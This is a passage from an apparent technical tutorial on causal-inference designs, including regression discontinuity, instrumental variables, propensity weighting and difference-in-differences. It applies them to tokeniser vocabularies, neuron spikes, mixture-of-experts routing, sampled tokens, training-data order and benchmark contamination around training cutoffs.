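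Few cases lie exactly at the cutoff, so researchers have to choose a window around it, called the bandwidth. Suppose 10,000 scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1 with the cutoff at 0. The outcome rises by 2 for each point of score, the award adds 0.5, and everything else adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing average outcomes on the two sides gives the following:

| Scores included | Expected difference | Standard error |
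|---|---|---|
| Within 1 of the cutoff (all) | 2.50 | 0.02 |
| Within 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Within 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

A narrow window removes the bias but leaves little data. In this example the relationship is straight, so fitting a line through all 10,000 cases would give the right answer, 0.5, with a standard error of 0.04. If the relationship is curved, fitting a line can make the curve look like a jump.

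### Checking for manipulation

The continuity assumption concerns outcomes that nobody observes, so no test can prove it. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) describes five checks that can expose violations. It applies them to a study of whether electing a mayor from an Islamic party in 1994 changed the share of young women in Turkish municipalities who completed secondary school. The running variable is the party's margin of victory.

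One check is to look for jumps in traits that the treatment can't have affected. Population, earlier election results and six other such traits showed no clear jump at a margin of zero. Another check is to count the cases on each side of the cutoff, since a surplus just above it would suggest that someone had pushed cases over. Within two points of the cutoff, the party had lost 47 municipalities and won 53, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.62).

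One of the other three checks repeats the analysis at false cutoffs, where there should be no effect. Another leaves out the cases closest to the real cutoff, which are the easiest to manipulate, and the third varies the bandwidth. In the Turkish data, a bandwidth of 17.2 points gave an increase of 3.0 percentage points and one of 11.6 points gave 2.4. Both 95% intervals, corrected for the bias from curvature, included zero. Adding the traits measured before the election narrowed the interval to between 0.2 and 6.1. The estimated effect stays positive, but whether it is statistically significant depends on the specification.

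Knowing how the scores were produced can matter more than any of these tests. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of a scholarship whose cutoff the parents know. If parents can appeal a grade, the students just above the cutoff include those with the most persistent parents, so the running variable has to be the original grade rather than the final one.

### Words that just missed the vocabulary

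A tokeniser's vocabulary has such a cutoff, and no one appeals to have a particular word moved across it. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common way to build a vocabulary, starts from single characters. It repeatedly finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text and merges it into a new subword, stopping after $K$ merges. $K$ is usually a round number that the developers chose beforehand. If "hello" is among the first $K$ subwords, the model receives it as one token. Otherwise it may receive "he" and "llo".

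*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* asks how this changes the probability that a trained model gives to the characters of "hello". Comparing all words inside the vocabulary with all words outside it would be misleading, because the words inside are more frequent. The researchers instead let the algorithm run well past $K$, which gave them a ranked list of the subwords that would have come next. The rank $\gamma_v$ of subword $v$ is the running variable, and the treatment is $W_v = 1$ if $\gamma_v \le K$. The outcome is the log-probability of the subword's characters $\mathbf{c}_v$, averaged over the contexts in which they occur:

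$$Y(v) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{contexts}}\big[\log p(\mathbf{c}_v \mid \text{preceding text})\big].$$

For a string that the tokeniser splits in two, the model's probability is the product of the probabilities of the two pieces. The estimand is the jump at the cutoff,

$$\psi_{\text{RD}} = \lim_{k \to K^-} \mathbb{E}[Y(v) \mid \gamma_v = k] - \lim_{k \to K^+} \mathbb{E}[Y(v) \mid \gamma_v = k],$$

and the estimator chooses a smooth function $f$ and a jump $\psi$ to minimise

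$$\sum_{v} \big(Y(v) - f(\gamma_v) - \psi W_v\big)^2$$

over subwords in a window around $K$. With a straight line for $f$, which is what the researchers mainly used, this is the regression for the merit awards.

In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary cutoff of 32,000, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, and strings just outside had −10.60. The difference is 2.88 nats, or a factor of $e^{2.88} \approx 17.8$ in probability, which the paper reports as 17. With WordPiece, another way of building a vocabulary, the effect reached 2.51 nats. The effect was smaller in larger models, at around 1 nat (a factor of about 2.7) with 850 million parameters. It differed little between models with 340 million and 850 million parameters, so it may not vanish with further scale.

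A model that had learned the true distribution of text would show no effect, since the probability of "hello" in a given context doesn't depend on how the word is split into tokens. The effect is large in an untrained model that gives every token the probability $1/|\mathcal{V}|$, where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. One token then has a negative log-probability of $\log|\mathcal{V}|$ and two have a total of $2\log|\mathcal{V}|$, so the gap is at least $\log|\mathcal{V}|$, or about 10.4 nats for 32,000 tokens. The gap fell sharply in the first 2,000 training steps but then grew slowly until training ended at step 50,000, although one would expect it to close steadily.

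The usual check of counting cases on each side of the cutoff is uninformative here, because every rank belongs to exactly one subword. Checking whether other traits, such as frequency and length in characters, jump at the cutoff would be informative. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 subwords in the window and settled once there were at least 1,000 on each side. More flexible choices of $f$ gave similar but noisier results. Ranks are whole numbers, so "just below the cutoff" can never mean closer than one rank. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) describes an alternative for such cases, which assumes that treatment is as good as random within a small window instead of taking a limit.

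The estimate applies to subwords near rank 32,000, which are fairly rare. The researchers take the almost flat trend in the outcome on both sides of the cutoff as a sign that the result extends further. But a flat trend shows only that strings on the same side of the cutoff have similar probabilities at different ranks. It doesn't show what would happen to a very common word if the tokeniser split it. The effect was smaller with a cutoff of 8,000, where the neighbouring strings are more frequent.

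The paper also suggests that a positive effect could justify a larger vocabulary. That goes beyond the estimate, which measures how much probability a string gains where it occurs. Probabilities sum to one, so a gain for one string means a loss for others, and the design doesn't measure that loss.

The outcome here was a probability, but the same design could use an activation. A researcher could compare words on either side of $K$, at their last token, to test whether a probe reads a word's meaning more easily when the word is a single token. The main obstacle is that developers rarely publish the ranking beyond the cutoff, even for open models such as Pythia and OLMo, so the researchers had to train their own tokenisers and models.

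### Neurons that barely fire

A biological neuron has a cutoff of its own. It adds up its inputs and sends a pulse, called a spike, when the total passes a threshold. Lansdell and Kording (2023), in *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning*, use this to estimate a neuron's effect on a reward $R$ that depends on the whole network's output. With $H_i = 1$ if neuron $i$ spikes during a short trial, the effect is

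$$\beta_i = \mathbb{E}[R \mid do(H_i = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid do(H_i = 0)].$$

Comparing trials with and without a spike gives the wrong answer when neurons share inputs. Those inputs may make several neurons fire together, and any of them could be responsible for the reward. But a trial in which the neuron barely fired and one in which it almost fired differ very little in the rest of the network. Let $Z_i$ be the neuron's highest total input during the trial, $\theta$ its threshold and $p$ the width of the window. The estimator is

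$$\hat\beta_i = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \theta \le Z_i < \theta + p] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \theta - p < Z_i < \theta].$$

Lansdell and Kording had to calculate $Z_i$ without the reset that follows a spike. Otherwise an input just over the threshold would look the same as one far above it.

The estimator was tested on simulated networks, where the true effects could be calculated. With two neurons receiving correlated noise, wide windows reproduced the confounded answer, while narrow ones removed the bias but made the estimate noisier. Allowing a slope on each side of the threshold made wider windows usable, as in the merit-award example. In larger networks, the error of the simple comparison varied by a factor of about a thousand as the correlation between neurons increased, while that of the threshold estimator hardly changed until the correlation reached 0.99. When inputs were nearly uncorrelated,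 however, the simple comparison was more accurate because it used all the trials.

The method worked best when neurons fired rarely and irregularly, so that fluctuations in the input, like luck in an exam, determined whether they crossed the threshold. Lansdell and Kording suggest that real neurons could use the same comparison to learn, but their evidence for the estimator comes from simulation.

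### The spike that could not happen

Sometimes a rule or event changes the chance of treatment without fully determining who is treated. For example, a threshold on a blood test may make patients eligible for a drug that some of them decline. Oldenburg, Moscoe and Bärnighausen (2016), in *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology*, call this a fuzzy design and analyse it with an instrumental variable. If eligibility raises the share of patients taking the drug from 20% to 70% and the share recovering by 10 percentage points, the drug's effect is $0.10/0.50 = 0.20$, or 20 percentage points, among compliers, the patients who take the drug only because they are eligible.

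*Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to connections between neurons. Optogenetics lets experimenters make neurons fire by shining light on them, but the light usually reaches many neurons at once. If neurons A and B both respond to the light and neuron C fires shortly afterwards, either A or B could have caused C to fire.

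Their instrument is the refractory period, a few milliseconds after each spike in which a neuron can't fire again or is much less likely to. If A happened to spike just before the flash, it stays silent while its neighbours respond. Let $Z = 1$ if the neuron spiked in the two milliseconds before the flash, $X = 1$ if it spiked in the two milliseconds after, and $Y = 1$ if the downstream neuron spiked in the two milliseconds after that. The Wald estimator divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment:

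$$\hat\beta_{\text{IV}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 0] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 1]}{\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 0] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 1]}.$$

If C fires after 12% of flashes when A can respond and after 12% when it can't, the numerator is zero and A has no effect on C. Lepperød and colleagues list what the estimator needs in general:

- **Relevance:** the instrument changes the treatment, as refractoriness does by blocking the spike.
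- **Exclusion restriction:** the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment.
- **Independence:** the instrument and the outcome have no common cause.
- **A condition on the effects:** for example, that they are linear or the same in every trial, or that the instrument never pushes the treatment in opposite directions in different trials.

Independence is doubtful in a brain, because a burst of activity across the network makes A more likely to have just fired and C more likely to fire next. In a simulation where only B drove C, an ordinary comparison made it look as if A did too. The instrument removed most of this bias but left a slightly negative estimate for A. Lepperød and colleagues then used difference-in-differences, subtracting from each variable its value one window earlier, which brought the estimate for A close to zero.

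The exclusion restriction could fail too. The spike that made B refractory also travels to C and may itself raise the chance that C fires. Refractoriness would then have a second route to the outcome, and the estimate of B's effect would be too small.

The method also needs a lot of data. The estimates settled only after about a million flashes, or about 14 hours at the simulated average of one flash every 50 milliseconds. For inhibitory connections, difference-in-differences without the instrument did better. All these results come from simulation, because no recordings existed with known connections and suitably timed flashes.

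### Near-ties at a router

The closest thing to a spiking threshold in a language model is the router in a mixture of experts. Models of this kind replace the MLP in some layers with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, the router computes a score $s_i(h)$ for every expert and uses only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is the weighted sum

$$\sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(h)\, E_i(h),$$

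where $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ its weight. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) examines what happens when a selected and an unselected expert tie. The output jumps there, and a tiny change in the input can swap the two.

No published study seems to have used such ties as a natural experiment. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) comes close by comparing a selected expert with the highest-scoring one that the router left out. But it evaluates both on the same token and doesn't compare tokens on either side of the boundary.

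In principle, a researcher could choose an expert $j$ and use as the running variable

$$m_j = s_j(h) - (\text{the } k\text{-th highest score among the other experts}),$$

which is positive exactly when the router selects $j$. The study would compare some outcome, such as the logit of a hedging word, between tokens with $m_j$ slightly above and slightly below zero. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a related margin, the gap between the last selected score and the next one. That gap shows how close a token is to the boundary, but it is never negative, so it can't show which side a particular expert is on.

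Continuity is fairly plausible here, because the scores change smoothly with the activation and ordinarily nothing else in the layer switches at $m_j = 0$. The design needs no added randomness, since the prompts already vary and their mix only has to change smoothly across the boundary. A researcher could check this by comparing topic, position and word frequency on the two sides. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert can process, which would make the design fuzzy because a token with a high enough score can still be kept from its expert.

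Narrower windows contain fewer observations, as they do with exam scores. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, the share of inputs within a distance $\delta$ of a routing boundary shrinks at least in proportion to $\delta$. A window one-tenth as wide typically holds about one-tenth as many tokens. For a model that processes billions of tokens, the loss may not matter much.

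What the estimate would mean is a harder problem. At a tie between $j$ and a rival $r$, the two have equal scores and so, in the usual designs, equal weights. The jump in the layer's output is therefore

$$g(h)\,\big(E_j(h) - E_r(h)\big).$$

This is the effect of swapping one expert for another, averaged over whichever experts have router scores close to $j$'s, not the effect of removing $j$. If the router has learned to send tokens to the experts that process them best, tied experts should be about equally useful. The estimated effect on the model's loss would then be close to zero, even for an expert that the model needs for other tokens.

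In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), blocking one expert lowered the measured output probability by 33.7% on prompts about time, and blocking another lowered it by 23.2% on prompts about geography. Blocking random experts had no effect. Blocking two other experts had almost no effect because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts.

*Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) offers a more suitable reading of such local estimates, in which the jump at a cutoff is the effect of moving the cutoff slightly, per additional case treated. For a router, that is the effect of sending a few more tokens to expert $j$, which would interest someone adjusting the router more than someone asking what the expert does.

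If researchers have the model's weights, they can more simply force the swap on a single token and observe both outcomes, without comparing different tokens. Near-ties are still useful for choosing where to intervene, because a forced swap there gives the later layers a signal they could have received after a tiny change in the input. Zeroing an activation may give them one they would never receive. Researchers could also use forced swaps to test the observational estimate before relying on it for a retired model whose routing scores survive only in logs.

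### Thresholds without a jump

Ordinary artificial neurons also have thresholds, but comparing barely active neurons with almost active ones doesn't work for them. A common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs $\max(0, z)$ for a total input $z$. When $z$ is 0.01, the output is 0.01, so a neuron that has barely switched on has almost no influence. A regression discontinuity at $z = 0$ would show no effect for any ReLU neuron, however important.

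The slope does change at zero. Suppose that the outcome depends on $z$ through the neuron with weight $w$ and through all other routes with slope $b$:

$$y = b z + w \max(0, z).$$

The slope is $b$ below zero and $b + w$ above it, so the difference between the slopes is $w$, and the other routes cancel as long as they are smooth. Economists call this a regression kink design. It needs more data than a design based on a jump, because slopes are harder to estimate near a boundary than levels, and any curvature in the other routes can be mistaken for a kink. Many current language models use smooth activation functions, which have no kink.

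Some sparse autoencoders set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, so the feature's value jumps there. But the model runs without the autoencoder, which is a tool for analysis, so crossing the threshold can't make the model's output jump.

### Sampled tokens

A language model's sampler provides actual randomness. One way to sample is to draw a number $U$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1, divide that range into intervals as wide as the tokens' probabilities, and choose the token whose interval contains $U$. The boundaries between intervals are the cutoffs, and $U$ is the running variable. As Oldenburg and colleagues note, a regression discontinuity whose running variable is a random number is a randomised trial. Its result isn't limited to cases near the cutoff, because $U$ is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome.

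Every sampled transcript is therefore a long series of small randomised experiments on the text, with exactly known assignment probabilities. This removes a major difficulty of matching, where researchers have to estimate those probabilities, called propensity scores. They still have to adjust for them when comparing transcripts from different problems. Suppose a model reasons for 1,000 tokens about hard problems and 200 about easy ones, whatever its first word is. It opens with "Okay" on 80% of the hard problems and 20% of the easy ones. If half the problems are hard, traces that begin with "Okay" average 840 tokens and the others 360, although the word has no effect on length.

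Comparing samples from the same problem would remove the difference. When each problem has only one sample, a researcher can weight each trace by the inverse of the probability of what happened:

$$\hat\tau = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left[\frac{D_i Y_i}{e_i} - \frac{(1 - D_i)\,Y_i}{1 - e_i}\right],$$

where $D_i$ records whether trace $i$ began with "Okay", $e_i$ is the probability that the sampler gave to that token, and $Y_i$ is the trace's length. In the example, both weighted averages are 600 and the estimated effect is zero.

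*Beyond the Opening* (2026) studied this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model usually began its reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were substantially longer. This comparison pools different problems, so it could have the same flaw as the example. The researchers then forced every problem's trace to begin with each of the four words in turn, and the difference in length persisted, so the first word does affect length. Weighting the original samples could have shown this without forcing, at least for problems on which each word had a reasonable chance of appearing. A word with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000 when it appears, and a few such traces can dominate the estimate.

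Weighting also requires a record of the probabilities, or a model that can recompute them. These must be the probabilities after any adjustment by the sampler, which often excludes unlikely tokens. An excluded token cannot appear, so the data contain no information about its effect. If the sampler always takes the highest-scoring token, there is no random draw, and the design becomes a regression discontinuity in the gap between the two highest logits. As with the router, it can then estimate effects only at near-ties.

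Comparing samples from one problem doesn't randomise every property of the response. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer mathematics problems and related a score computed from each response to whether the answer was correct. It subtracted each problem's average and controlled for length, repetition and the model's confidence. Differences between responses to one problem come from the sampler, but the score summarises a whole response, and an early mistake could lower both the score and the chance of a correct answer. Length also results from earlier draws, so controlling for it can introduce bias.

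The paper therefore also intervened, either removing 20% of the reasoning tokens or stopping later tokens from attending to them. Accuracy fell most when the chosen tokens had high values on a related score, less when they were random, and least when their values were low. The sampler randomises individual tokens, given the text so far, so claims about anything larger need further assumptions or a test of this kind.

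### From a random token to a component

A randomly sampled token looks like an ideal instrument for an activation. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a feature $a$ raises the logit $y$ of a hedging word later in the text. The sampler draws either "perhaps" ($z = 1$) or another word ($z = 0$), and the draw changes the feature. The researcher can easily verify relevance, and random sampling guarantees independence once the researcher accounts for the token probabilities.

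The exclusion restriction is what fails. Information about the token can pass around any component through the residual stream, the vector that the layers add to. Later positions can also attend to the token in every layer. To see what this does to the estimate, let the token change the feature by $\pi$, the feature change the outcome by $\beta$ per unit, and all other routes together change it by $\delta$:

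$$a = a_0 + \pi z, \qquad y = y_0 + \beta a + \delta z.$$

The Wald estimator then gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[y \mid z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid z = 0]}{\mathbb{E}[a \mid z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[a \mid z = 0]} = \beta + \frac{\delta}{\pi}.$$

If the feature has no effect on the logit ($\beta = 0$) but the token raises the logit by 1 through side routes, the estimated effect of the feature is 1 divided by the amount the token raises the feature. The estimate is 0.5 when the token raises the feature by 2, and 10 when it raises the feature by only 0.1. The bias is therefore larger when the token barely moves the feature, and collecting more transcripts makes the estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

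The exclusion restriction holds if the treatment is the whole set of activations at the token's position, in every layer, because the token can affect later text only through them. But the study then shows only that the token affects later text, which the random draw alone already established. If the treatment is narrowed to one feature, the token can also affect later text through all the others. Similarly, researchers can use a near-tie at a router to estimate the effect of swapping two experts, but not to identify which later component transmits that effect.

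Using several tokens gives a partial test. If every token affected the outcome only through the feature, and the feature's effect were constant, each token would give the same ratio. Suppose "perhaps" gives 0.5 and "roughly" gives −0.3. Then at least one of them affects the outcome by another route, or the feature's effect differs between contexts. Agreement would be less informative, because words with similar meanings probably share these other routes too. To separate the feature's effect from theirs, a researcher would have to hold the token fixed and change only the feature, as activation patching does.

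## What can the order and dates of training data reveal?

Developers usually shuffle the training data, so a given passage comes early or late in training by chance. At any saved checkpoint, the model has trained on some passages and not yet on others, and the two groups are alike on average. Dates also divide text, because a model can't have trained on a problem first published after its developers stopped collecting data. Researchers use both divisions to estimate how training on particular text affected a model, without training another one.

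### Subtracting the progress the model would have made anyway

A model's predictions improve on nearly all text as it trains, so when a passage becomes more probable after the model trains on it, only part of the rise is due to that passage. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in untreated cases from the change in treated cases over the same period.

Suppose a passage has an average log-probability of −3.0 per token at one checkpoint. The model then trains on it, and at the next checkpoint the figure is −2.2. Meanwhile, passages that the model has not yet trained on rise from −3.1 to −2.6. The estimated effect is

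$$\hat\tau = \big[-2.2-(-3.0)\big] - \big[-2.6-(-3.1)\big] = 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3.$$

Looking only at the trained passage would give 0.8. Comparing the passages only at the second checkpoint would give 0.4, including the trained passage's existing lead of 0.1.

The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the training, the passage would have risen by 0.5 like the others. The groups may start at different levels, as long as they would have changed by the same amount. If the passage were a contract and the model were improving quickly on legal text, the passage might have risen by 0.7 anyway, and the true effect would be only 0.1. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together at earlier checkpoints, but they can't observe how much the trained passage would have risen without the training.

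The method also assumes no anticipation, meaning that training on the passage has no effect before it happens. This holds for the passage itself, but if an earlier batch contained a near-copy, the method estimates the effect of an additional exposure rather than the first.

### Memorisation profiles

Lesci and colleagues applied this design to Pythia. Let $Y_c(g)$ be a passage's log-probability at checkpoint $c$ if the model trains on it at step $g$, and $Y_c(\infty)$ its log-probability if the model never does. Their estimand and estimator are

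$$\tau_{g,c} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_c(g) - Y_c(\infty) \mid G = g\big], \qquad \hat\tau_{g,c} = \big[\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big],$$

where $G$ is the step at which the model actually trained on the passage, and the bars are averages over the sampled passages in each group.

Shuffling makes parallel trends plausible because chance alone decides a passage's place in the order, so passages due later should improve at the same rate as those due now. The later passages could serve as controls until the model trains on them, but their number shrinks to zero by the end of a pass through the data. Lesci and colleagues instead used 2,000 passages from a validation set that the models never trained on. These remain available throughout, but they may differ slightly from the training passages because Pythia's developers removed duplicates only from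 the training data. A constant difference of this kind does not bias a difference-in-differences estimate.

Measuring the change in each passage's log-probability between two checkpoints also reduces noise, since some passages are always easier to predict than others. If the log-probabilities at the two checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$ across passages, the variance of the estimate is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of a simple comparison at one checkpoint. With $\rho = 0.95$, the variance is a tenth as large.

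Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers treated all passages within each 1,000-step block as if the model had trained on them at the same time. They sampled about 100 passages per block and followed them through the first pass over the data, in six models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They call the estimates for every combination of $g$ and $c$ a memorisation profile. Each row traces one block from the checkpoint just after the model trained on it to the end of the pass.

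The first estimate in a row was larger early in training and roughly followed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. The effect then faded, levelling off about 25,000 steps after exposure. Larger models showed stronger and more lasting effects, while the smallest showed no detectable lasting effect. By the end of the pass, many early blocks had no significant effect left, and the last blocks had the strongest effects. The profiles were similar across model sizes, so the 410-million-parameter model's profile predicted much of the 12-billion-parameter model's.

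Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes the model learn a passage strongly but also overwrite earlier ones, whereas the small updates near the end of training preserve more. The data fit this explanation, but a later block differs from an earlier one in its learning rate, how much the model has already learned and how much training follows. Shuffling identifies the effect of training on a passage at step $g$, but it doesn't show which of these conditions makes that effect differ between steps.

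### Does later data leave a stronger trace?

The recency effect contradicted an earlier result. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, tested whether memorised sequences came disproportionately from late in training. The number of memorised sequences per batch closely fitted a Poisson distribution with a constant rate, which suggested that order hardly affected memorisation.

Lesci and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to the choice of measure. Memorisation in the earlier sense requires the model to reproduce the next stretch of text exactly, so a small rise in log-probability seldom changes the result. When they switched from log-probability to the share of tokens predicted correctly, most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model also disappeared.

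Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, confirmed that order matters with a test that needs no control group. They computed the rank correlation $r$ between each training sequence's log-probability and its position in the shuffled order. If a model did not come from that training run, the expected correlation is zero whatever the data contain, because the shuffle was random. For $n$ sequences, the test statistic is approximately

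$$t \approx r\sqrt{n}.$$

In Pythia and OLMo, the correlation $r$ was typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 explains a ten-thousandth of the variance in the ranks, but with a million sequences it is ten standard errors from zero. So order has a real effect on average, but we can learn almost nothing about any single passage from it.

The test can also expose errors in the records that such a study depends on. It showed that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model labelled as using deduplicated data had almost certainly trained on the original data instead (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Lesci and colleagues had excluded their 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the documented order, and the wrong label probably explains the mismatch.

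Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix It in Post"*, accept the newer results, although Biderman co-wrote the paper that reported the original null finding. They add that "later means better remembered" is an incomplete rule. In work they review, models took in new sequences most readily 10–20% of the way through training.

### A coin flip inside an official training run

A randomised experiment now provides a closer check. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, using the same order as the official run but replacing about 0.2% of the data slots. They had matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which member of each pair to insert. The official model served as a twin that had trained on neither.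 With $L$ for the average log-probability per token, they estimated

$$\hat\tau = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big(L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{twin}}\big)(d_i^{\text{in}}) - \big(L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{twin}}\big)(d_i^{\text{out}})\Big].$$

This is again a difference of differences, but between two models instead of two checkpoints. For 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, one exposure raised the log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token, making each token about 2% more probable.

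The second subtraction was essential. Papers from the preprint server arXiv that the researchers never inserted also gained 0.0421 nats per token, apparently because the new model had trained on other arXiv papers. The effect of inserting a particular paper was only 0.0232. Comparing the two models on the inserted papers alone would have given roughly the sum, about 0.065, and overstated the effect almost threefold. Lesci and colleagues' controls also remove such spillover if it affects trained and untrained passages equally.

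Banaei and colleagues found that a document's effect at the end of this training stage depended only weakly on when the model had trained on it. Yet documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates had lost at least 79% of their measured peak effect by then. The learning rate falls to zero over this stage, so early documents probably have a large effect that fades, while late ones have a small effect that has little time to fade. Whether recent data have the strongest effect therefore seems to depend on the training schedule.

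Individual documents remained hard to identify. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the untrained documents, the comparison with the twin flagged only 3.8% of the trained ones. But thirteen matched pairs gave 80% power to detect training on a collection. After the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, 89% of the effect remained, so researchers can learn something about the released product by studying the base model.

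The insertion covered one small model and one training stage. *Hubble* (2025), another experiment, includes six one-billion-parameter models whose developers inserted test passages only during chosen periods of training. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to run such experiments by editing a batch of training data and retraining from a nearby checkpoint, which takes less computation than a full run.

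### Problems published before and after a cutoff

These studies need the training data and their order, which most developers keep secret. But many developers announce a training cutoff, the date they stopped collecting data. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) used the September 2021 cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as a natural experiment to test whether these models solved programming problems partly because they had trained on the solutions.

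A fall in success after the cutoff would not settle this, since recent problems might simply be harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore also counted how often each problem's name appeared in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their regression for problems from the competition site Codeforces can be written as

$$\operatorname{logit} p_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_i + \beta_2\log G_i + P_i\,(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 D_i + \gamma_2\log G_i).$$

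Here $p_i$ is the chance that the model's code passes a test case of problem $i$, $D_i$ is the problem's difficulty, $G_i$ is its count on GitHub, and $P_i$ is 1 if it appeared after the cutoff. The link between $G_i$ and success should persist after the cutoff if popular problems are easier for reasons unrelated to training, but vanish if the link reflects exposure during training. The table shows how the odds of passing change when $\log G_i$ rises by one, with 95% intervals.

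| Model | 6,738 problems before the cutoff | 1,378 problems after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

For GPT-4, the link disappeared. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was significant before the cutoff but not after. However, the two intervals overlap, and the estimates differ by only about 1.3 standard errors. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the regression treats test cases as independent trials even though test cases for the same problem tend to pass or fail together. On Project Euler, a smaller collection of mathematical puzzles, neither model solved any of the roughly 70 problems from after the cutoff, so there was no link to estimate.

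Two findings complicate this result. The typical input in a public test case grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it, so the problems differed in more than exposure. The researchers also asked the models to give a problem's title from its number, a more direct test of memorisation, and found no connection between success and GitHub counts before or after the cutoff.

A cutoff date is also a less sharp threshold than a vocabulary limit. People keep copying and discussing a problem for years, so one published a month before the cutoff may appear in the training data hardly more often than one published a month after it. A regression discontinuity at the cutoff could therefore find no effect even if the model had memorised older problems. A wider window includes older problems that appear more often in the training data, but the problems themselves may also have changed more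 over that period.

### The same papers, with and without a drop

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, showed that the wording of questions can determine whether a model's accuracy falls after its training cutoff. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on theorems from arXiv papers spanning 26 months around the cutoffs of eight models. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 percentage points after the cutoffs, although the models may well have trained on the earlier papers.

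Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions made from abstracts, however, fell after the models' cutoffs. It fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three older models on one set of questions, and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three newer models on another set, made from papers in the 26-month sample. Rewriting problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark known for such a drop, also removed the drop.

This is probably because gap-filling questions, unlike reworked ones, repeat the training text. Flat performance across the cutoff therefore doesn't prove that a model never trained on the material, since training on it may not have helped with these questions.

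### Cutoffs in 2026

Researchers still compare results from before and after training cutoffs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested ten methods for improving AI-written code. On an older benchmark that the models had probably trained on, almost all the methods lowered the share of correct programs from the two strongest models. On programming contests held after every model's cutoff, no method clearly changed that share. Training on the older benchmark may explain the difference, but the strongest models also had close to perfect scores on it, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise.

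Such comparisons depend on the stated cutoff date, which often covers only pretraining and not the later stages, called post-training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives an example. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026 with a stated cutoff of January 2025. The physics olympiad in the title took place between those dates, in July 2025, so its questions could have entered the post-training data. Material is safely new to a model only if it appeared after the model's release and the model can't search the web.

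Little test material exists from after a recent model's training cutoff. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions from after their cutoffs as on earlier ones, but only three questions were recent enough to test GPT-5.4 this way. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 forecasting questions and again on 94 whose answers came after the cutoffs. The two rankings correlated at only 0.53, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. Since 46 of the 94 questions were new, the change of questions may explain part of the difference.

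Adding more questions would not remove the confounding. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found a difference of 1.6 percentage points between periods before and after GPT-4.1's cutoff, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The paper notes that this interval doesn't bound the effect of exposure, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) compared research tasks of the same difficulty level and found no consistent advantage for tasks from before the cutoff, though some of its groups were very small.

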